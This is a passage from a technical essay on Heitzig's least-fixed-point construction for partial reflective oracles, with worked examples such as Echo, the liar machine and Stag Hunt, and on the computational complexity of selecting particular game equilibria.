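Enlarging C can only enlarge F(C), because every subset of the smaller set is also a subset of the larger one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, which every other fixed point contains. The oracle reports this set. To find it, one starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly, adding limits if necessary. If the answer has no influence on the event, the result is the ordinary probability.

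### The least fixed point for Echo

Heitzig doesn't discuss reflective oracles, and Echo's code doesn't specify how to respond to a set. Suppose Echo outputs 1 if every number in the set is above 1/2, outputs 0 if every number is below 1/2, and otherwise flips a fair coin. We must also specify what Echo does if it gets no answer.

If Echo flips a fair coin when it has no answer, the first application of F gives {1/2}. Echo flips a fair coin again when told {1/2}, so {1/2} is the least fixed point. If Echo instead outputs 1 with probability 0.3 when it has no answer, the first step gives {0.3}. Echo outputs 0 when told {0.3}, so the second step gives {0, 0.3}, and further steps do not change this set.

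| Probability that Echo outputs 1 without an answer | Set that the oracle reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0} |
| 0.3 | {0, 0.3} |
| 1/2 | {1/2} |
| 0.7 | {0.7, 1} |
| 1 | {1} |

The report is unique in each row and does not depend on how the queries are listed. But what the program does when the oracle gives no answer determines the report, so whoever writes the program makes the choice instead of the oracle. NicerBot's ε had a similar role. Likewise, in Stag Hunt, if hunters who get no answer consider their partners equally likely to hunt stag or hare, they hunt hare, and at the least fixed point they all hunt hare. The rule then selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is inefficient.

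In the startup example, Heitzig sets the probability of success at 0.4 when there is no answer, which is below the unstable value of 0.8. The least fixed point consists of roughly the interval from 0.10 to 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.40, so it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig also defines a more even-handed report, the smallest fixed point that contains the no-answer value and every self-fulfilling probability. This report is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90 in the startup example, and {0, 1/2, 1} for Echo with a fair coin as its response to silence. Heitzig regards the choice between the two reports as a real modelling decision, so the designer keeps some discretion.

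### Whether the result is a reflective oracle

When the least fixed point is a single number, it can serve as the cutoff of a reflective oracle. The report {1/2} for Echo, for instance, corresponds to answering its query with a fair coin flip. A report such as {0, 0.3} does not correspond to any reflective oracle, because Kusum's definition requires one cutoff for each machine and history, and the two numbers give opposite answers at a threshold of 0.2. To represent such a report, the oracle would need a third answer, "undetermined", and every program would need a rule for responding to it.

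The set can also be less informative than any reflective oracle. Under every reflective oracle, the liar machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose the machine responds to sets as Echo does but with its outputs reversed, and outputs 0 when it receives no answer. The first step gives {0}. Given {0}, the machine outputs 1, so the second step gives {0, 1}. Given {0, 1}, it flips a coin, which adds 1/2, so the least fixed point is {0, 1/2, 1}. If the oracle may report only intervals, it reports the whole interval [0, 1]. Heitzig's construction therefore gives a weaker, imprecise kind of oracle, although some of its reports are precise.

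The Knaster–Tarski theorem can be applied without sets if raising predictions never lowers the probabilities they describe. Echo and Stag Hunt meet this condition, so each has a lowest and a highest fixed point. An oracle that always chose the highest would lead both hunters to hunt stag, but only because hunting stag is labeled action 1. The theorem can't be applied this way to the liar machine, because a higher prediction lowers its probability of outputting 1.

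A trained system may also keep some influence after the choice is removed. Heitzig proposes training a network only to predict f and leaving the search for the fixed point to a separate procedure. But the search uses predictions of f for many reports that the oracle never makes. Those predictions can't be checked against outcomes, and errors in them could still change the answer. Heitzig lists how to estimate these values as an open question.

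### The cost of computing a particular equilibrium

Because suitable finite sets of queries correspond to finite games, results about the difficulty of finding equilibria also apply to finding reflective answers.

| Task in a finite game | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find any equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Decide whether some equilibrium has a total payoff above a given level | NP-hard |
| Decide whether some equilibrium avoids a given action | NP-hard |
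| Find the equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects | PSPACE-complete |

The first task always has a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. (With three or more players, the probabilities may be irrational, so the task is to approximate them.) The next two tasks ask whether a particular kind of equilibrium exists. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that such questions are NP-hard, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a simpler proof that covers many of them. Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula into a two-player game that always has an equilibrium in which both players take a default action with a low payoff. The game has a better equilibrium, in which neither player uses the default action, only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The default payoff can be arbitrarily small, so it is also hard to guarantee any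 fixed fraction of the highest total payoff.

A strong cooperative oracle's answers about these players would reveal whether the formula can be satisfied, because the players would never be at the default if a consistent alternative were better for both. The partial-oracle construction can require solving equally hard problems. Suppose a program outputs 1 if the first player uses the default action, and the query about whether this ever happens is first in the list. If the algorithm tries low answers first, its final answer to that query is 0 exactly when some equilibrium avoids the default.

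The tracing procedure is harder still under standard assumptions. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that carrying out Harsanyi and Selten's selection process is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Both tasks can be pictured as searches through a network of separate paths whose ends are equilibria. Finding any equilibrium only requires reaching the end of some path, but the tracing procedure must reach the end of the path that starts from its initial guess, which may be exponentially long.

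Goldberg and colleagues proved the same about the equilibria found by the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classical method for two-player games that also follows a path from a fixed starting point.

Heitzig's sets can also take a lot of computation to find. For an answer of d numbers, the paper gives a finite procedure that is accurate to within 3d/k and takes at most ((2k + 1)ᵈ − 1) × 2dk² + 1 steps. At an accuracy of 0.03, this limit is about 4 million steps for one number and 26 billion for two, and a single step may have to consider very many subsets. A yes-or-no question can be much easier. If f is continuous and increasing for single-number reports, and its value for a set always lies within the range of its values for the set's members, the least interval runs from the no-answer probability to the fixed point reached by applying f repeatedly.

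All these results concern the worst case, and small games such as Stag Hunt are easy under every rule. The results matter most to players who compute an oracle instead of being given one. Such players can coordinate by agreeing on every detail of the algorithm, but applying a rule that also guarantees efficiency or follows Harsanyi and Selten's theory may be much harder than finding an equilibrium.
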